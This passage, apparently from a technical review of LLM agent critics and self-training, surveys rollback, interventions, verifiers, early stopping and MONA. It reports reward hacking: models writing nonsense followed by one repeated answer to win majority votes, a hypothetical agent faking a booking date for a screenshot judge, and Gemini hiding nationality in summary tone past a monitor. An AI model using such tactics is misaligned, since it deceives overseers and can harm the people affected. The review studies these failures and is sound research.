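Voting is harder to use for single actions than for arithmetic problems. It helps with arithmetic because correct solutions all agree, while errors tend to scatter over many wrong answers. A vote among proposed clicks mostly measures the agent's habits. On the members-only booking site, for example, the best move is to scroll down to the log-in link, but that move would usually lose the vote.

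### Going back after a bad step

An agent that follows one path and backs out of mistakes needs fewer judgments than a tree search. In *WebRollback*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for live websites. After each action, the model critiques the new page and decides whether to continue. If it decides to go back, it picks one from a list of all earlier pages, and software reopens that page's address in the browser. The same model fills every role, so this is self-critique.

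They compared it with an agent that never rolls back and with the best-first search that Koh and colleagues used, which always moves to the page with the highest score. The table shows full task success, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model and test | No rollback | Best-first search | Critique and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
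| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100 tasks from both | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

The gains over no rollback are between two and six points, and the smallest are within the variation between runs. But the pattern is consistent, and the number of steps on the websites hardly changed, although every step now also needs a critique. With GPT-4o, best-first search jumped between pages about twice as often, 7.0 times per task against 3.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page halfway to the goal may get a low score because it shows no sign of success yet, which sends the search to a page that only looks more promising. Deciding whether the current page is a mistake avoids comparing scores from different pages.

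Reopening a web address reloads the page but doesn't necessarily restore the state of the website. If the agent has confirmed a reservation and then returns to the booking form, the reservation still exists, and submitting the form again may create a second one. The agent would have to cancel the reservation separately, possibly for a fee, and the restaurant may already have turned another customer away. Smaller steps can also be hard to undo, since the form may come back empty and the free table may be gone by the time the agent returns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle payments or emails, and suggest that agents be more cautious before such steps.

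### Interrupting an agent that was doing well

Stepping in can rescue a failing attempt, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as a condition. Let $q$ be the agent's failure rate without help, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

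$$q\,r - (1-q)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $q > d/(r+d)$. If alarms rescue 25% of a booking agent's failures and ruin 10% of its successes, they help only when the agent fails more than 29% of the time. An agent that already books the right table 80% of the time would lose three points.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small separate critic to predict failure and let it interrupt three agents, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. The critic was very accurate (AUROC 0.94), but on HotPotQA, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success from 64% to about 38%. No type of intervention improved any of the three agents there. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 5.8% to 8.6%. A high failure rate without intervention may also help to explain the gains from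 rollback on live websites, where agents without rollback failed at half to four-fifths of their tasks.

Better-timed interruptions would bring only a limited gain. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions without interruptions, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when interruptions came at the same rate but the critic didn't choose the moments. Nearly all the damage came from interrupting one of the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the right track. Even if the critic had interrupted only attempts that were going to fail, the gain would have been only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, but an agent that makes real reservations can't simply do that.

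One way to limit interruptions is to call the critic only when the agent's choice of action seems uncertain. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) calls it when the agent's probability is spread over many actions or when the top two actions have similar probabilities. The critic is the same model with a different prompt, and the agent takes the action it suggests. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 78.3% with about the same number of tokens as an agent without a critic. The higher figure includes the effect of fine-tuning the agent on its own successful attempts, so the critic doesn't account for the whole gain.

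An agent's uncertainty is an imperfect sign that it needs help, though. The booking agent's probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% are spread out, with 84% of the maximum entropy, but the two most likely moves are equally good, so a critic would help little. If the agent instead gave a 95% probability to pressing "Find a table" too early, it would probably go ahead under this rule.

### Which interventions help at a doubtful step?

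*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the value of intervening. The researchers took 1,864 attempts by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, at ALFWorld chores, WebShop purchases and AppWorld tasks, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. For every step except the last, they replayed the attempt up to that step, intervened in each of four ways, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

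The four interventions were

- a reflection on the goal, written by the agent's own model,
- a critique with a corrected next action, from a critic that could inspect a copy of the environment,
- an action chosen by a stronger model, and
- advice from the agent's own model after it had read notes on common failures in other tasks.

On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful attempt lowered the average score with all four methods, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Advice based on notes was the most reliable of the four. Letting software choose among them at each step did not improve results further.

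A score that is poor at identifying failing attempts can still help find the steps where intervening is useful. P(True), the model's probability that its own step is right, was among the weakest signals for telling failed attempts from successful ones. For Qwen it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. It was nevertheless the most consistent guide to where an intervention would help, though a weak one. For the advice based on notes, the typical rank correlation within an attempt between P(True) and the measured gain from intervening was only 0.15. Stated confidence was even less useful, because Gemma gave 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

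The best place to intervene was not usually where the agent went wrong. In the AppWorld attempts that could be saved, a judge working with hindsight tended to place the first error in the last third of the attempt, but help was most effective in the middle. The usefulness of an action therefore differs from the usefulness of interrupting after it, and a critic trained to score actions may be poor at scoring interruptions.

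Li and colleagues used their measurements to train a monitor that predicts the gain from intervening at each step, based on P(True) and 13 other measures of uncertainty. It intervenes only when the predicted gain passes a threshold, which they set so that the monitor would disturb at most 5% to 30% of successful practice attempts. Used during the task, the monitor raised Gemma's success rate on AppWorld from 69.0% to 73.6%, Qwen's on AppWorld from 65.5% to 66.6% and Qwen's on ALFWorld from 52.5% to 71.1%. Intervening in every AppWorld attempt instead lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points. The drawback is that each new combination of agent, task and intervention needs its own replays, which require an environment that software can reset.

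### Judges other than the agent itself

A self-critic needs no training, but it runs the agent's full model again for every judgment. The alternatives do much of their computation before the task starts.

| Judge | Preparation | Extra work during a task |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critic | None | At least one more run of the agent's model for each judgment |
| Value model trained on search results | Tree searches on practice tasks, then training | Several proposals per step, each scored by a small model |
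| Checklist scorer | Expert demonstrations, then training | One checklist per task and a score for each step |
| Small separate critic | None, or training on replayed tasks | One run of the critic and a second run of the agent for each reviewed step |
| Verifier of finished attempts | Design and testing against human labels | One review per attempt, plus any retry |
| Statistical stopping rule | Typically a few hundred attempts with known results | A judge's score after each step and a trivial calculation |

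Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, trained a value model with 1.3 billion parameters. As in Agent Q, they ran a tree search, formed pairs of better and worse actions, and applied DPO. But they ranked the actions using only the search results, and they left the agent unchanged. The trained model scores an action by the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before, the same ratio that underlies the progress advantage. At run time, the agent proposes five actions and takes the one with the highest score.

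With Phi-3-mini as the agent, the average reward on WebShop rose from 0.30 to 0.61. The reward was 0.50 with three candidates and 0.63 with seven, so the gain levelled off much as in the calculation above. The value model also helped agents that hadn't produced its training data, raising GPT-4-turbo's reward from 0.58 to 0.64. It ordered 83% of new WebShop pairs correctly and only 67% of HotPotQA pairs, but it improved results on both. A value model with accuracy well below 90% can evidently still help choose the next action, even if it would mislead a longer search.

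Zhai and colleagues also directly compared the value model with self-critique. GPT-4o-mini's average reward on HotPotQA was 0.31 on its own, 0.39 when it reflected on its work, 0.46 with a value model, and 0.48 with both. Reflection lowered the smaller Phi-3-mini's reward from 0.20 to 0.15. The value model needs practice tasks with known results, but fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 tasks were enough for a clear gain. During use, the main extra computation is generating five proposals instead of one.

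A checklist gives the judge something more concrete to look for. For the restaurant booking, it might list the right restaurant, date, time and party size. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) trains a model to score web agents' steps against such a list. The model can still make common errors, such as giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, or misjudging a page because it overlooks the effect of earlier actions. Checklists also introduce an error of their own, since the model may list a step that the website doesn't offer, such as using a nonexistent filter.

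A separate critic can help even when it is much smaller than the agent. *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large commercial model with an open critic of at most 32 billion parameters. The critic reads each proposed action before it is carried out and either approves it or explains what is wrong, and the agent then writes its final version. Checking actions beforehand suits customer service, where an agent may have only one chance to change a booking. In simulated customer service and travel planning, the agent succeeded more often with a small critic than alone, and the small critics did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in the same role, or better.

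Jiang and colleagues train the critic further by replaying tasks the agent often fails and keeping the successful attempts in which the critic objected at least once. These attempts teach the critic which objections can lead to success. But a critic trained only on hard tasks may object too often on easy ones, where interrupting is least justified under Vasudev and colleagues' condition.

### Checking finished attempts and stopping early

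A verifier judges a finished attempt, and software can then accept the result, try again or ask a person. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares its verifier with people on 106 attempts at web tasks. The two agreed in 79.6% of cases on whether the task had succeeded, and in 72.8% on whether the agent had worked properly along the way.

Letting the verifier inspect the environment itself can improve its verdicts. According to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a verifier that makes its own checks without changing anything raised accuracy on one computer-use benchmark from 84.7% to 92.9%. For a restaurant booking, it could open the list of reservations instead of relying on the agent's last screen. But the check comes after the booking, so it can't prevent a wrong reservation.

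Stopping a hopeless attempt early saves money, but frequent checks produce false alarms. If each check wrongly stops a good attempt 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, then 14 checks, about one for each step of an OpenTable booking, would stop 51% of the good attempts. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn any judge's scores into a rule that limits false alarms over the whole attempt. After each step, the rule computes how much more typical the scores so far are of failed attempts than of successful ones:

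$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{success})} = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_t$ are the scores, $g_t$ is the probability of success that a simple statistical model estimates from them, and $\pi$ is the agent's usual success rate. If the agent normally succeeds 60% of the time and the estimate from the scores is now 20%, then $M_t = 4 \times 1.5 = 6$.

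To set the alarm level, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest $M_t$ reached in each of a set of successful attempts, then choose a level that few of them exceeded. Because the rule uses the maximum over all steps, the limit on false alarms holds however often software checks $M_t$. With their settings, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful attempts. The limit also requires new tasks to resemble those used to set the level.

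On HotPotQA, with a limit of 40%, the rule caught 78% of failing attempts and stopped 31% of good ones. With the same nominal limit, the judge's raw scores caught 84% of failing attempts but stopped 60% of good ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the rule cut token use by only 16%, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. A user who mainly wants correct answers would probably rather use the extra tokens.

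Restarting a stopped attempt could recover some of that accuracy. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising attempts and uses 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a restart can succeed by luck, even if the alarm was no better than chance. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing methods that get the same number of attempts.

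## What happens when a model is trained on its own scores?

A bad score used in a search harms only that attempt. In training, the score changes the agent, which then produces the actions to be scored in the next round. If the actor and critic share weights, each round also changes the critic.

Errors can build up even when the critic stays frozen. Suppose the critic rates the premature press of "Find a table" 0.8 and opening the date field 0.7, although the true Q-values are 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose also that each round of training follows the formula in Agent Q's Theorem 1, with the previous round's agent as the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, every round multiplies the odds of the press against the date field by

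$$e^{(0.8-0.7)/0.1} \approx 2.7 .$$

At first the agent presses the button a fifth as often as it opens the date field. After two rounds of training it presses the button 1.5 times as often, and after three rounds four times as often. This ratio rises even though the critic's error never grows, because each round of training applies the error again.

Measured results can reverse this. If half of each score came from the critic and half from the true success rates, the press would score 0.6 and the date field 0.7, and the odds would shrink by the same factor every round.

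A critic that keeps learning might correct its error, or it might become more lenient towards whatever the agent now does. A frozen critic can't become more lenient, but training may lead the agent to pages and justifications that the critic misjudges.

### StraTA's penalties for wasted steps

*StraTA*, a training method from May 2026, uses the same model as agent and critic. Before acting, the agent writes a short plan, which stays fixed for the whole attempt. Afterwards, the model reads the plan and the list of actions, and flags the steps that neither followed the plan nor advanced the task. Each flagged step loses $\kappa = 0.1$ of its reward. The judging earns no reward, so the critic changes only as a side effect of training the agent.

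The rest of the reward comes mainly from the result of the attempt, which all its steps share. A quick success earns close to 1 and a failure earns 0, so a flagged step in a quick success still gets about 0.9, far more than an unflagged step in a failure. With $\kappa = 1$, that flagged step would get about as little as a step in a failed attempt.

The small weight doesn't always limit the critic, though. When all attempts under a plan fail, steps differ only in the critic's penalties and any deductions for long or malformed replies. GRPO's standardisation then enlarges the critic's penalties. If the critic flags 10 of 100 steps, the flagged steps get −3.0 and the others +0.33, whether $\kappa$ is 0.1 or 0.01. A good critic could help most in these groups, because every attempt has the same result, but for the same reason a bad critic's errors go uncorrected.

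The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-3B with different parts of the method. "Varied plans" means the software picks plans that differ as much as possible from each other.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| Plans and self-judgment | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Varied plans | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| Varied plans and self-judgment, $\kappa = 0.01$ | 84.5% | 73.3% |
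| Varied plans and self-judgment, $\kappa = 0.1$ | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| Varied plans and self-judgment, $\kappa = 1$ | 87.1% | 61.8% |

Adding self-judgment to ordinary plans improves results by just under three points on each benchmark. Adding it to varied plans improves them by 0.7 points on ALFWorld and 8.8 on WebShop. At $\kappa = 1$, WebShop success falls below that of the version with plans only, so the critic's opinion needs to weigh less than the result. The effect isn't smooth, however. A penalty of only 0.01 raised WebShop success by 8.7 points but lowered ALFWorld success by 3.4. Standardisation might explain why such a small penalty matters, but some of these differences may be due to chance.

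The StraTA paper also compared the agent's judgments with those of GPT-5.5, using 200 attempts from the start of training and 200 from training step 50. The two agreed on 72.6% of the agent's steps at the start and 90.1% at training step 50. Of the steps that GPT-5.5 flagged as problematic, the agent also flagged 74.1% at the start and 89.2% at training step 50. Precision, the share of the agent's flags that GPT-5.5 agreed with, barely changed, rising from 80.3% to 80.9%.

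This is encouraging, but the two versions of the critic judged different attempts. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62% of steps at the start and about 31% at training step 50, when attempts were also shorter. Shorter attempts with fewer faults may be easier to judge. Having both versions judge the same attempts would show whether the critic itself improved. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong about which steps helped, and an error that both models make counts as agreement.

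An agent penalised for leaving its plan might learn to only appear to follow it. To check for this, GPT-5.5 audited 200 attempts from each environment without seeing the agent's own judgments. It flagged possible deception in 1.5% of the ALFWorld attempts and 3% of the WebShop attempts, but confirmed none. Zero confirmed cases in 200 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the count excludes any deception that GPT-5.5 failed to detect.

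### Training the critic as well

StraTA does not reward its critic directly, so the critic may or may not improve. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) does reward the critic directly. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems and writes a short critique after each step, ending in a verdict of right or wrong. The model first learned to imitate critiques by GPT-5 and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

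During that training, the critique earns 1 if its verdict on the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise:

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \mathbf{1}[\,s_T = z\,],$$

where $s_T$ is the last verdict and $z$ records whether the answer was in fact right. This reward affects only the words of the critiques, so the model can't earn it by changing its solution. The verdicts on earlier steps have no labels of their own and share the credit for the last one. The critic therefore has a credit assignment problem too.

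The table compares the resulting model with a version trained without the critique reward. The answer labels are real, but the step labels come from GPT-5-mini.

| | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.2% | 42.6% |
| Right answers accepted | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| Wrong steps flagged | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| Right steps accepted | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| Flagged steps that were wrong | 57% | 49% |

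The critic found far more errors, mostly because it became less lenient. The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that about half of its flags were false alarms according to GPT-5-mini's labels. Those labels are also strict, since GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps wrong on one set of contest problems, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 10.1% wrong.

Xu, Lan and colleagues then trained the model using its verdicts on its own steps as an extra reward for its reasoning. Accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They conclude that their formula gave no robust gain. I would not have expected much more, since half of the steps the model flagged were correct. The study covers one small model and one training run, so a better critic might still produce a gain.

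In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software engineering agent compares pairs of its own attempts that both passed the tests and chooses the one with better debugging habits. Every ten training steps, another model, Kimi K2.5, judged 200 of the same comparisons. Agreement between the two models, measured by an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, stayed around 0.6–0.7 but fell somewhat later in training. The agent's results still kept improving. The tests had already removed failed attempts, so a wrong verdict could only favour one working repair over another.

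Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, applies self-critique to tasks without checkable answers. Moonshot's announcement gives the example of writing a research report. The model writes several responses, then acts as critic, comparing them in pairs. According to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first trains the critic on preference data and gives it written criteria, some of them by human annotators. Moonshot keeps refining the critic during reinforcement learning, using attempts at tasks that a program can check.

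Training Kimi K2's critic on mathematics and code is meant to keep its scores accurate, but this assumes that such practice also improves its judgments of essays. The model's benchmark scores can't show whether it does, because they reflect the whole training process.

### Learning from written critiques

A penalty of 0.1 makes an action less likely but doesn't show what was wrong with it. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train agents on explanations of their mistakes. An expert model reads every step of an agent's attempts and writes a critique and a better action for each wrong one. The researchers keep the mistake in the training example, add a message that the action was incorrect, and train the agent to produce the critique followed by the correction. They don't ask the trained agent for critiques when it works on a task.

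Training on both critiques and corrected actions beat training on the corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 points across eight combinations of agent and benchmark. Training on critiques without the corrections always beat training on corrections after the same mistakes.

In two of the eight combinations, Gemma 4 31B critiqued its own attempts. The table shows its success rates on WebShop and on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop.

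| Gemma 4 31B | τ²-Bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Trained on corrected actions | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Trained on critiques and corrections | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| The same after a second round | 65.4% | 62.1% |

The second round of training on self-critique erased almost all the gain on τ²-Bench, although it helped a little on WebShop.

The critic also saw the benchmark's reference actions and grading criteria, which gave it a large advantage over the actor. When Zeng, Cheng and colleagues withheld this information from the critic, the three smaller agents scored an average of 7.5 points lower on τ²-Bench, though all three still did better than before training. The researchers didn't repeat that test with Gemma 4 31B as its own critic, so the results show that a model can learn from its own explanations of mistakes when it has the reference answers, but not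 that it can do so without them. Gemma 4 31B also played the customer and judged some of the requirements in τ²-Bench, so an agent that learned Gemma's preferences may have had a slight advantage.

### A rise followed by a collapse

The clearest failures come from training without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. This reward measures agreement among answers rather than a critic's opinion of an action, but in both cases the model that receives the reward also determines it.

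Training a model on its own scores worked well at first. On two of three training sets, accuracy on new problems peaked at about the level reached by training with the true answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy initially rose just as fast but peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving when the model was trained with the true answers.

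The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write a string of nearly random words followed by the same final answer for every problem. All 32 solutions therefore agreed and earned full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to unrelated science questions. It correctly worked out a mass of 68.4 grams in one question and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed in another, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received full reward each time.

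The StraTA agents showed nothing like this, but their main training runs lasted only 150 steps, with as many attempts per step as in Shafayat's experiments. The comparison with GPT-5.5 stopped at step 50, and a self-critic that seems to work at that point could still fail later.

The collapse is predictable from how the rewards are calculated. Suppose 18 of the 32 solutions share a wrong answer. After subtracting the average reward, each of those 18 gets +0.44, while every other solution gets −0.56, including any correct ones. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single problem, this training moves the model towards whichever answer it already favoured.

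The early success is hard to explain if majority voting only reinforces a model's most common answers, because some of those answers change from wrong to right during training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) tested a model on 66 hard problems for which its most common answer was wrong. After 20 training steps on other problems, with answers rewarded for matching the majority vote, its most common answer was right for 13 of the 66.

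### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each training step combines the updates from a large batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so one wrong label does little harm. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch push the model in the same direction.

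Purely random errors don't. If each reward $r$ of 1 or 0 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r .$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant term $\varepsilon$, so the credit is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$ but keeps its sign. With 30% of the labels wrong, the training signal is 40% of its usual size and still points in the right direction on average.

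To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of training under different rewards with the direction of training under the true answers. In the table, 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that training on that reward makes the model worse. The estimates are corrected for sampling noise and can slightly exceed 1.

| Reward | Wrong labels | Direction |
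|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| More errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

To create errors that depended on length, the researchers marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. These errors ruined the training, although the same number of random errors had done no harm.

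This matters for critics of actions because their known faults are systematic. A critic that mistakes visible progress for usefulness will overrate pressing a button too early on a booking site, buying too hastily in a web shop, and running a copy command before changing folders. Those errors would all push the agent in the same direction. A critic that is right 80% of the time could therefore train an agent very well or very badly, depending on which 20% it gets wrong. None of the accuracy figures for step critics show whether their errors are systematic, and the experiment covered only mathematics.

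The explanation also has limits within mathematics. On a standard test set, the most common of 64 answers was correct 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of majority-vote training, and 84.5% after 20 steps of training with the true answers. Errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. The training runs were far too short to reach the point where Shafayat's model collapsed.

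### Which anchors help?

A small set of problems with known answers can prevent the worst outcome by showing when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems and tracked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping at that peak kept most of the gain. The check shows when the reward has stopped measuring anything useful, though it doesn't improve the reward itself. Somebody could check a booking agent in a similar way by comparing a few dozen of its reservations with the restaurants' records.

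Two other remedies need no labels. One is to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model being trained can't raise its reward by making its answers agree. In Shafayat's experiments this was stable and worked about as well. The other is to train only on the third of the problems where the model's answers already agree most, which delayed the collapse considerably. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question alongside the original. Accuracy stayed stable with this method but declined sharply with ordinary majority voting.

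Freezing the labels may have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one, but carried much less of the training signal that the true answers would have provided. They recommend labelling with the current model and using fresh, varied problems. One study measured accuracy after long training and the other measured the content of single updates, so both may be right, in which case labelling with a frozen model makes training safer but slower.

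A reward that the model can't influence is a stronger remedy than any of these. StraTA uses the environment to determine whether an attempt succeeded, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* uses the true answer to determine whether the critic was right, so an agent can't earn either reward just by agreeing with itself.

But most web tasks have no such referee, and a model often takes its place. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) observes that reward hacking has spoiled most attempts to train on a language model's judgments, and that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 avoided them for this reason. One defence is to narrow the judge's task. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which lets the grading criteria develop along with the agent, tells its judge to assess one behaviour at a time and not to guess whether the attempt succeeded. If the judge finds a violation,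 it must copy out the offending action word for word, which makes invented violations easy to detect. An agent could still learn to avoid the listed behaviours while doing something equally bad.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Basing rewards on results creates a problem when the agent can influence how those results are measured. Suppose GPT-4-V approves a restaurant booking if the final screenshot shows the requested date, 22 May. An agent might reserve a table for the wrong day and then set the date in the site's search bar to 22 May. If GPT-4-V approves the booking, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps and makes the agent more likely to repeat them.

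Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because the steps earn their undeserved reward only in combination. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent it even when the overseer can't detect the trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the reward now plus everything expected later:

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} r(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

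MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. This estimate is a usefulness score that must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. An overseer who sees the agent change the search bar after making a reservation would find the step pointless and withhold approval. GPT-4-V's later verdict can't add to the step's reward, because training no longer passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

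Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

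In the other task, Gemini had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't encode nationality, because its summary earned no reward from the later decision.

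An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the point of the steps. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from winning undeserved approval with a single action. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

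MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval score. In a further experiment, a summary's approval depended on how well a frozen model made the loan decision using it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it. Agent Q blends its critic's ranking with search values that also depend on results, which corrects some of the critic's errors but loses MONA's protection. StraTA loses it too, because every step shares in the final reward.

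### When the overseer is the model itself

Part of the argument still holds if a copy of the model replaces the human overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, in the sense that controlling them would not raise the reward for its current action. The proof doesn't depend on who gives the approval. The method also worked in the loan experiment, where the agent and the monitor were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

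However, that monitor checked for only one thing that people had chosen in advance. Its judgment also contributed little, since the results were much the same when the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in one experiment. These results are therefore good evidence for ignoring later rewards, but not that a model can judge whether its own plan is sound.

Replacing MONA's human overseer with a copy of the model removes the reason to trust the plans that win approval. The agent is then limited to plans that the model, rather than a person, expects to turn out well. These may include plans no person could understand, and they include plans the model is wrong about. The frozen critic that rated the premature press 0.8 would keep approving it, and under MONA's rule no failed booking could correct the score.

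The agent also still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, even through manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with human overseers, who might believe a false account of what an action will achieve. A self-critic may be easier to manipulate because it shares the agent's blind spots.

The argument is weaker still if the agent and overseer share weights during training. The proof assumes that the overseer stays the same while the agent learns, but with shared weights, every update to the agent also changes the standard for the next approval. Using a frozen copy of the model as the overseer avoids this, but the copy keeps the errors it had when it was frozen. People could check a sample of its approvals to find those errors, but that would bring back some of the human labelling that self-scoring was meant to avoid.
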